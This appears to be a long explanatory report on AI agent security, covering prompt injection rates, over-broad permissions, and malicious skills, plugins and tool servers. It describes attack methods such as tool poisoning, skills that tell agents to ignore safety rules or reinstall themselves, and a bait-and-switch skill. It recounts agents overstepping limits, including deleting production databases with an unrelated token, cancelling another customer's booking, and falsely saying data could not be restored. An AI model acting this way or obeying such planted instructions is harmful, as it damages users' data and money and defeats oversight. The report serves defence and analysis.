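| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close to the measured rate at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred. If attackers learned from their failures, the measured rate should have been higher than the prediction. The most likely reason it was lower is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed in the easy ones within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

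The measured figures are almost exactly what we would expect if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The true pattern may be different. Attempts within a scenario may also have been similar, so that if one failed, the others were likely to fail too. A different attacker might still succeed in the hard scenarios, as the human competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study showed.

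Narisetty and colleagues say that the model's chance of failure "climbs toward certainty under repetition". That claim is stronger than these figures support, since ten times as many attempts did not quite double the rate. Their more cautious conclusion, that such a defence makes incidents rarer without setting a limit on them, holds.

For a business, the variation between scenarios may matter more than the average. A test covers many different tasks, but an invoice agent repeats much the same task thousands of times. In the example above, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed if the agent's task were one of the vulnerable ones, and would fail every time if it were not. The 4.7% average doesn't describe either case, so a company needs to test its own agent on its own work.

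### Figures for recent models

Anthropic publishes detailed results from prompt injection tests in its system cards, the reports on pre-release testing that accompany its models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and later those for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported the result for Fable 5. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported the figures for Opus 5. "Safeguards" here means protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

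| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser, no safeguards | Average per attempt | 31.5% |
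| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | Average per attempt | 0.5% |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen use | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |

The same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another, as Opus 4.6 was. The benefit of safeguards also varies. They cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, but even with safeguards, Opus 4.6 still failed more than half the time when an attacker had 200 attempts through the screen. A vendor's claim that its model resists 99% of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards used.

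Recent models have generally done better. On the benchmark used for Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8 let through 0.5% of single attacks and 5.5% of attacks when the attacker had fifteen attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, calls the model the company's most robust yet on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

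Resistance has not improved steadily, though. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero in its coding test, yet Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in the coding test that Digital Applied describes. Either the later attacks were stronger or the later model was weaker at resisting them, and in both cases the earlier zero did not guarantee future results. The benchmarks have also changed. Anthropic developed the one used for Opus 5 with Gray Swan and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the previous one. The new benchmark draws on 1,130 attack patterns. If those patterns stay fixed, a low attack success rate is weaker evidence that Opus 5 would resist an attacker who adapts to it in particular.

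Comparing suppliers is harder. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It reports a robustness score, in which higher is better, according to VentureBeat. The twelve broken defences also looked strong when tested against known attacks. In the late 2025 comparison with Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but those models are now about a year old. To compare models fairly, testers would have to hold the task, the attacker's budget and the safeguards constant. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method of this kind, which isolates one variable at a time and draws on a study of 14 models.

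### Whether a low rate is good enough

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. In the same post, the company was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly can keep reducing the risk and making attacks harder. OpenAI therefore treats injection much as banks treat fraud, as a permanent problem that a business can tolerate if losses stay low.

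The figures since then have strengthened the case for accepting some risk. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than any of its other test scores. Companies also employ people who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and they manage that risk without eliminating it. If an agent only drafts replies for a clerk to check, the time it saves may outweigh the harm from an occasional hijacking.

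The comparison with staff is limited, because an attack that works on one copy of a model may work on every company's copy, while an email that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next. An attacker can also buy a copy of the model and practise on it without alerting anyone. PYMNTS describes even a 1% success rate for adaptive attacks as a meaningful risk.

How often attacks succeed against a particular company also depends on how many arrive, which is much less certain than how the models perform. The table shows how often an attack would succeed against an agent that processes 5,000 outside messages a day, at two of the single-attempt rates above (0.2% for Opus 5 and 4.7% for Opus 4.5).

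| Share of messages that contain an attack | Attacks per year | One success every... (at 0.2%) | One success every... (at 4.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 78,000 | 23 | 21 years | 11 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,825 | 100 days | 4 days |
| 1 in 100 | 18,250 | 10 days | 10 hours |

The top row uses the frequency that the academic survey found on public web pages, and the bottom row is close to the share of long malicious prompts in Check Point's data. Neither source measured company mailboxes. The gap between the rows shows that readers can infer little from a model's score alone. Most planted instructions are cruder than the attacks in these benchmarks, so the success rate for ordinary attacks may be lower.

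A determined attacker can choose how many messages to send and to whom. At a 2.0% chance of success within fifteen attempts, someone who sent fifteen messages to each of 1,000 companies with similar agents could expect to succeed at about 20 of them. The real number could be far higher or lower, because the companies' agents would probably share strengths and weaknesses.

A detector can reduce the number of attempts if the company blocks a sender after the first suspicious message. But at this volume, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages, it would hold back about 50 a day. If one in every 1,000 messages were an attack, the company would receive five attacks a day, so staff would review about ten harmless messages for each attack, even if the detector caught every attack.

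Whether one successful injection every 100 days is tolerable depends on what the agent can do. A business might accept a misleading summary every few months, but probably not a supplier payment sent to a criminal's account.

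## Over-broad permissions and permission errors

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection, and companies often grant permissions that are too broad. The table compares the rights an invoice agent gets from a finance manager's account with those it needs to pay one invoice that matches its contract.

| System | Rights the agent holds | What one payment needs | Excess rights |
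|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read the invoices mailbox; read other finance mailboxes; send to any address; delete messages | Read one message; send one confirmation | 2 |
| Contracts | Read; edit; delete | Read one contract | 2 |
| Supplier records | Read; change bank details; add suppliers | Read one record | 2 |
| Payments | Pay any account; approve sums above the clerk's limit; cancel payments; export the payment history | Pay one sum to the account on file | 3 |
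| Administration | Give other people access | Nothing | 1 |

The agent holds 15 rights but needs only five for the payment, and even those five are too broad. If the company has 400 suppliers with one contract each, the agent can read 399 contracts unrelated to this invoice. Some of the ten excess rights are more dangerous than others. Deleting messages could cause confusion, but changing bank details could divert every later payment to a supplier.

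The company can't remove all ten, because the agent may have to cancel a mistaken payment next week and export the payment history for a report at the end of the month. The other eight would still serve no purpose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a coding agent. To summarise the open issues in one code repository, the agent needs two read-only tools. The user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task will often include more than any single task requires.

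### How agents come to hold too much access

The quickest way to connect an agent is often to let it sign in as an employee, which gives it every permission the employee has, including those the employee never uses. In March 2026, the security companies Cyera and Oso published an analysis of 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Workers opened only 9% of the sensitive data available to them, and 31% of workers could change or delete such data.

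The 96% figure is ambiguous. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains it as the share of workers who take no action in most applications, and adds that the active 4% use just 17% of their permissions. On that reading, the share of permissions in use would be nearer 1% than 4%. Some unused permissions are also necessary, since an accountant may close the annual accounts only once a year. Still, on either reading, far more permissions are granted than used. This excess was harmless partly because employees seldom explore systems they have no reason to open, whereas an agent can search all of them in response to a single request.

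AI assistants can also expose files that a company has shared too widely. A salary list in a folder open to all staff may go unnoticed for years because nobody looks there. An assistant that searches everything its user can open may find the list and quote from it, and an attack like EchoLeak could then send it outside the company. Cyera found that 13% of workers could reach regulated data. In some of the Salesforce customer databases it examined, nearly 30% of users had administrator rights, compared with a recommended 2–5%.

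Some companies use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. An account shared by several agents needs the combined rights of them all, so an invoice agent that shares one with a payroll agent can read salaries. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said they let agents operate under human identities. Nearly three-quarters said agents often received more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey also recorded respondents' impressions, whereas Cyera and Oso analysed permission records.

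Tokens are a security risk when they outlast the job they were created for. An attacker or an agent that finds a forgotten token in a file can still use it. A third of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey did not know how often they replaced their agents' credentials.

Even a careful administrator can grant only the categories of permission that a system offers. If a mail service has a single permission for reading and sending, an agent that only needs to read mail can also send it. Many cloud systems offer finer categories, but developers skip them by using a wildcard, a symbol that grants every action of a given kind. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured excess permissions in 789 serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. The applications had 538,390 permissions in total and needed 1,896. Extreme cases account for much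 of that total; the median application had nine permissions and needed one. Among applications with wildcards, 98.7% of the permissions were unnecessary, compared with 61.8% among the rest.

These were ordinary programs, so the practice of granting too much access predates agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, also ordinary programs, in which 99.8% had too much access. But an ordinary program performs only the actions its developer wrote, so many of its excess permissions go unused until someone takes control of it. An agent chooses its actions as it works and may use any permission available to it.

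Many companies review access only when they launch a system. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) describes developers who give an agent broad keys because this is the fastest way to get a demo working, and then use the same keys in production. Access also tends to grow after launch. Cyera found that more than 80% of access in business applications came from fixed profiles, which companies set up once and expand as people's roles grow.

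### When an attacker borrows the agent's access

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance that illustrates this failure with a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to vendors on its own. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop checking it.

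An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which nobody had guarded closely because it seemed to pose little risk. But the tool is part of a process that can spend money, and compromising it gives the attacker the agent's privileges. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not, without setting off an alert.

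The audit log accurately records that the procurement agent approved a payment it was authorised to approve, but not that the request came from an attacker. Someone checking the log for a break-in would look for unknown accounts or refused requests and find neither. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss the attack, since this agent routinely approves payments. Shared identities make the search harder still, and 68% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

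A second scenario in the guidance shows how an attacker can exploit an old permission check. To save time, some software stores the result of each check and reuses it (caching). A stored approval becomes outdated when the facts behind it change. Suppose the invoice agent confirms at 8 a.m. that it may pay a supplier, and the finance department suspends that supplier at 10 a.m. over suspected fraud. If the agent's software relies on the earlier approval, it will still pay the supplier at 11 a.m.

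In the guidance's example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored access decisions, it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, which the organisation had not properly separated from the first. The original decision might have been reasonable for a trustworthy component retrieving account details, but it should not have been applied to later requests without checking whether the component or the action had changed.

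### When an employee exceeds their own rights

An agent's legitimate users may also misuse it. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and, for that purpose, has permission to write almost anywhere in their file systems. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch on every device and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. These logs record network connections, so deleting them could destroy evidence of an intrusion.

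This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the system checked the agent's permission but not the employee's. The employee was allowed to use the agent and made the request through the proper channel. No instructions were planted in a document, so a filter that looks for them would not catch the request.

The organisation gave the agent access to logs that patching did not require, and it also failed to check what the person making the request was allowed to do. If it corrected only the first mistake, the logs would be safe, but the employee could still have the agent patch and restart a server that only the IT group should touch. The invoice agent has the same problem. A clerk who may approve payments of up to €5,000 could have it approve one for €50,000, because the manager's account allows it.

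### When there is no attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building with it. SaaStr reports that the database contained 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent could delete the data because it had direct access to the live database during development. Lemkin's team had assumed that testing and live use had separate databases, but both used the same one.

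Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as written instructions to the model, and SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze at the time.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards and it may not match what produced the action. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the two databases would be separated automatically. Replit now connects agent sessions to the development database.

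In a more complicated case on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and searched for an access token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took one request and nine seconds.

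Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes. Nobody had given the token to the agent for this task. An agent that can read a developer's files can use any credential in them, so a list of the permissions a company deliberately grants may badly understate what the agent can do.

The two companies disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad permissions. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that each one works everywhere. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available, but he accepts that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be partly right. Abdelwahab says that Railway's ordinary tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an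 environment, but Crane also wanted to limit what they could do there. Limiting the token to the test environment should have protected the live data, but a token for managing domains on the live site might still have been able to delete its database.

It is less clear whether written instructions had forbidden the deletion. Crane says that the agent broke both Cursor's rules and his company's own, and that it listed its violations when he asked. The rule it quoted bans destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The rule's intent clearly covered the deletion, and the agent's answer also referred to an instruction never to guess. Still, the case shows that written rules have a weakness besides the chance that a model will ignore them. Whoever writes them has to foresee each kind of harm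 or rely on the model to extend the rules sensibly.

As an immediate result, Crane's customers, the rental firms, had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, because Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same 48-hour undo period to that interface.

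The Australian gym case happened in April 2026 and became public in August. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, used an OpenClaw agent, also running Claude Opus 4.6, to book pilates classes. According to *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026), the agent first booked classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Bird then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It removed the person in first place, which moved Bird from fourth to third, and could not reverse the change when he asked. He had it write a security report to alert the gym's owners.

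The excess permission was in the gym's booking system, which did not check whether the customer cancelling a reservation had made it, so any customer could cancel anyone's booking. Bird could not have fixed this by restricting his own account. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the agent made a request that the gym's server should have refused.

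There is no report that Bird told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says he did not explicitly approve the removal, and cites the case as an example of the risk that an agent will achieve its goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. Most of the details come from a blog post that Bird has since deleted and from the agent's messages to him.

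These incidents don't show how often agents exceed their permissions. In an April 2026 survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. An agent can exceed its intended permissions without bypassing any control, as at PocketOS, where the token allowed more than Crane intended.

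Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use tools with more access than they need when they have a choice. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with six tools that could all complete the task. Three of the tools had more access than necessary. They also made some calls to the lower-access tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a violation whenever an agent used a higher-access tool before trying all the lower-access ones.

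Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B was worst, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the rates may be out of date, but the tendency to seek more access after a failure may last longer. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five scenarios, in 13 after one weaker tool had failed, and in 35 after two had. Errors unrelated to permissions often led it to seek more access, and the PocketOS deletion also began with an agent trying to get around an obstacle. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem, but worked less well once tool calls began to fail.

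The test is strict, since a person who had watched two tools fail might also try a stronger one. It also measures only which tool the agent chooses, and the stronger tool did no actual damage in these scenarios. Still, the result means that a company will overestimate an agent's restraint during an outage if it tests the agent only when every tool works.

Skills can also lead an agent to go beyond its task. *SkillScope* (2026) tested skills with 16,743 user tasks and confirmed that 7,033 of them (42%) led to actions or data collection that the task did not require, mainly because of the skills' written instructions.

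## Malicious skills, plugins and tool servers

Installing a skill, plugin or tool server lets a stranger write part of an agent's instructions, and often part of its code. Some authors use this to steal passwords or take over the user's computer. In three large studies that confirmed each case by hand, malicious skills made up 0.2% to 2% of the total. Companies struggle to identify them because automated scanners raise many false alarms and miss some attacks. Scanners also tend to check a skill only once, and its author can change what it does afterwards.

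### How a hostile extension acts

The most direct method is to put harmful code in a script that comes with the skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe a skill called math-calculator whose calculation script also opened a connection that gave the skill's author control of the user's computer. Such a script normally has the same access as the person who started the agent.

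In December 2025 the research team Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that was supposed to make GIFs but could also download and run ransomware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of attack to a "consent gap". A user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the skill can then read files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

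A skill's written instructions can also be malicious. Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for Cisco, describe a skill with instructions to send data silently to the skill author's server and to ignore the agent's safety rules so that it would not ask the user first. This is prompt injection, but the attacker has an advantage over someone who emails the invoice agent, because developers train models to distrust instructions in emails, whereas agents are supposed to follow skills. The Hacker News (2026) compares a skill's authority to that of the user's prompt.

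VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills whose instructions change how an agent behaves in later sessions. The security company Zenity (2026) found one that had the agent add a line to its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.

Some attacks need both instructions and code. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a skill for working with PowerPoint files. Its instructions required the agent to run a backup script after editing a presentation, and the script uploaded the file to an outside server. A reviewer who read only the instructions or only the script could miss the attack, because a backup step seems sensible and many legitimate skills also upload files.

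An author can also leave the harmful part out of the skill and have the agent fetch it from a web page. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of skills on one marketplace relied on unverifiable outside content, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Honest authors also have agents fetch instructions from the web. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, regularly checked the site and downloaded new versions of its own instructions. According to the report, Moltbook's operator could have used this to give malicious orders to all 1.5 million of the site's users.

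Tool servers add another route, because the model reads the description of every connected tool before deciding which to call. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using two MCP servers connected to the same agent. A legitimate server gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account, while the attacker's server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user had approved the attacker's server, it changed the tool's description to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tools. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number.

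The agent sent the messages through the legitimate server, using permissions the user had granted for ordinary chats. The attacker's server never had access to WhatsApp. Similarly, a currency converter's description could make the invoice agent put a different account number in its calls to the payment system. This technique is called tool poisoning, and an early study cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues found it in 5.5% of MCP servers.

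### The wave of malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the gym and Discord cases, became popular quickly in early 2026. Its users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub. On 2 February, the malware-checking service VirusTotal reported detecting hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), the skills looked like helpful automation but installed password stealers, backdoors and remote-access tools.

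Three days later, Snyk's researchers reported that they had scanned a copy of ClawHub that included skills already removed from the site, and had confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection, which can cause an agent to run code that a person would reject. Some skills linked to malware in their installation instructions, some contained disguised commands that sent out the user's data, and others included instructions for the agent to switch off security settings.

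At least one publisher was creating skills automatically and had produced more than 40 that followed the same pattern. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out, including some that another group, OpenSourceMalware, had already reported.

Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary with the date. Zhao and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. The number later passed 824, but by then ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8%. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March statement from Cisco that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the marketplace. That percentage implies a total of about 4,000 skills, close to the marketplace's size in early February. On 9 March it listed 18,412 skills, of which 800 would be about 4%.

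ClawHub now scans skills with VirusTotal and a separate language model, but attackers have kept publishing malicious ones. In June 2026 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) described another group of malicious skills. These counts cover published skills, and there is much less evidence about how many businesses installed one or lost anything.

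### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from less than 0.2% to 80%. The highest estimate comes from Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, which compared what each skill declared with what it did. The security company ESET had the largest sample, and its figures appear in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

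| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 49,943 from OpenClaw's registry | Any mismatch between declared and actual behaviour | 39,933 (80.0%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two community registries | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub | A critical security issue, found by scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
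| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub | Malicious, confirmed by running skills and manual review | 627 (0.9%) |
| ESET | About 900,000 | "Directly malicious" | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two community registries | Malicious, confirmed by running skills and manual review | 157 (0.16%) |

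Most of the gap comes from what Liu, Wang and colleagues counted as "vulnerable". They included deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their detector can't reliably tell these apart. A skill can qualify by asking for more permissions than it needs or by not specifying the exact version of a package it installs. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, because a tool that looks for weaknesses behaves much like an attack. The researchers thought 5.2% of all the skills had patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent.

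A month later, some of the same researchers collected a larger sample from the same two registries and tested that suspicion. Liu, Chen and colleagues called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials, and its code showed that the harm was intentional. Pattern matching flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills. The team ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, fewer than 4% of the skills originally flagged.

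The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157, because the team did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and stopped each run after 60 seconds. The figure also depends heavily on one attacker, who imitated well-known brands and published 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills.

Unit 42's 80% figure mostly reflects poor documentation. Unit 42 classified 163,754 mismatches by cause and attributed 81.1% to developers' oversights, such as failing to mention a helper program. It also found 2,490 skills (5.0%) that combined steps in a way that suggested an attack, such as reading a password and then sending data out, but it treats these as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks. Zhao and colleagues confirmed only 627 malicious skills in a larger collection from the same marketplace, so either many of Unit 42's candidates were harmless or Zhao's method missed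 many malicious skills.

The source of the sample also matters. ClawHub hosts files that publishers upload, and its confirmed rates are several times those of the two community registries, which mostly index projects on GitHub. Snyk's count includes skills ClawHub had already removed, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues could not include 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared. Some of these may have been deleted because they were malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted for analysis by people or services. People tend to submit files they already suspect, so the malicious share of such a sample would be hard to apply to a marketplace.

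For a business choosing skills today, the confirmed figures are the better measure of the risk from hostile authors. The "vulnerable" figures still matter because outsiders can plant instructions in content that a skill brings in, such as web pages or forum posts. In Snyk's data, 17.7% of ClawHub skills brought in such content, and most of their authors meant no harm.

### What the source repository reveals

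Marketplaces' own scanners produce even higher figures than the researchers did. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They suspected many were false alarms, because the scanners judged each skill on its own.

Many skills are part of a larger software project on GitHub, and the rest of the project can explain behaviour that looks suspicious in isolation. For example, a skill that reads a cloud password and runs commands is less alarming if it belongs to a well-documented tool for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore scored each flagged skill on how well it matched the project's code and documentation, and on the project's age, activity, size and popularity. Of 2,887 flagged cases with a repository to check, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

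This is strong evidence that the marketplace figures are inflated, but 0.52% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. It covers only flagged skills with an available repository, and the researchers describe their score as a way to decide what to review first. An attacker could also earn a good score by getting a skill accepted into a respected project.

Some marketplaces list a skill by its repository address and do not keep a copy. If the owner abandons the project, someone else may be able to take over the address and put new content there, and the marketplace will keep sending users to it. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories open to this kind of takeover, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

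### What scanners catch and miss

Static scanners search a skill's files for warning signs, such as code that reads stored passwords or disguises its own contents. They are quick and give consistent results, but they can't determine whether a behaviour suits the skill's purpose. Ou and colleagues point out that a skill that deploys software may well need to run commands and use the network, while one that processes documents probably does not. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' comparison, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best purely static method were malicious.

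Other scanners have a language model read the skill. The model can check whether a skill's behaviour fits its purpose and notice harmful instructions in plain English, which a search for suspicious code would miss. But the skill's description of itself can mislead the model. For *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits wrote four openly malicious skills, three of them in under an hour in total, and used them to get past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. Several of these scanners combined pattern matching with a model.

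Trail of Bits blames the design of skill scanners more than any particular product. Running a strong model over every file is expensive, so scanners tend to use weaker models, read only part of a long skill or skip some types of file. As with prompt injection detectors, an attacker can also test a skill privately against a public scanner and revise it until it passes.

Legitimate skills can look malicious too. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office documents contain a script that loads compiled code into another program, a technique malware also uses. The script apparently does this to work around a restriction in Anthropic's own sandbox. A scanner that passes the script because it includes an explanation may also pass malware with a similar explanation, while a scanner that ignores explanations will block useful software. Scanners rarely agree, perhaps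 partly because they handle such cases differently. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them flagged.

Run-time scanning avoids some of these problems by running the skill and recording what happens. Zenity's free service, AI Total, gives the skill to a working agent in a sandbox containing fake passwords and sensitive-looking files. It records which sites the agent contacts, which packages it installs and which files it touches. If disguised code runs, the scan records what it does, even if the skill's instructions explain it falsely.

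But a run-time test can detect only what happens during the test. The PowerPoint skill uploaded a file only when someone edited an existing presentation, so a test that created a new one would have missed the upload. A skill can also be harmless until a certain date, or until its author changes a page it links to.

Some checks run inside the agent. In June, VirusTotal (2026) released tools that let OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, look up files as they work. The tools can block a file outright only if it is an exact copy of one VirusTotal has already identified as malicious, and by default the agent carries on if the service is unreachable. The tools never upload scripts or text automatically. These choices protect confidential documents and prevent needless interruptions, but a new malicious skill made entirely of text would get through.

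### AIR's test and Zenity's findings

In June 2026, two researchers at the security firm AIR showed how much a one-time check can miss. They built a skill called brand-landingpage for creating a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no harmful code, but its instructions told the agent to rely on an online guide to install the Stitch software, and to do so without involving the user.

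Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that an honest author might give all the same advice for a new product. The only thing wrong was the guide's web address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

At first, the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, and it was accepted after a few days. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the guide at that address with a page containing instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have used any access the agent had.

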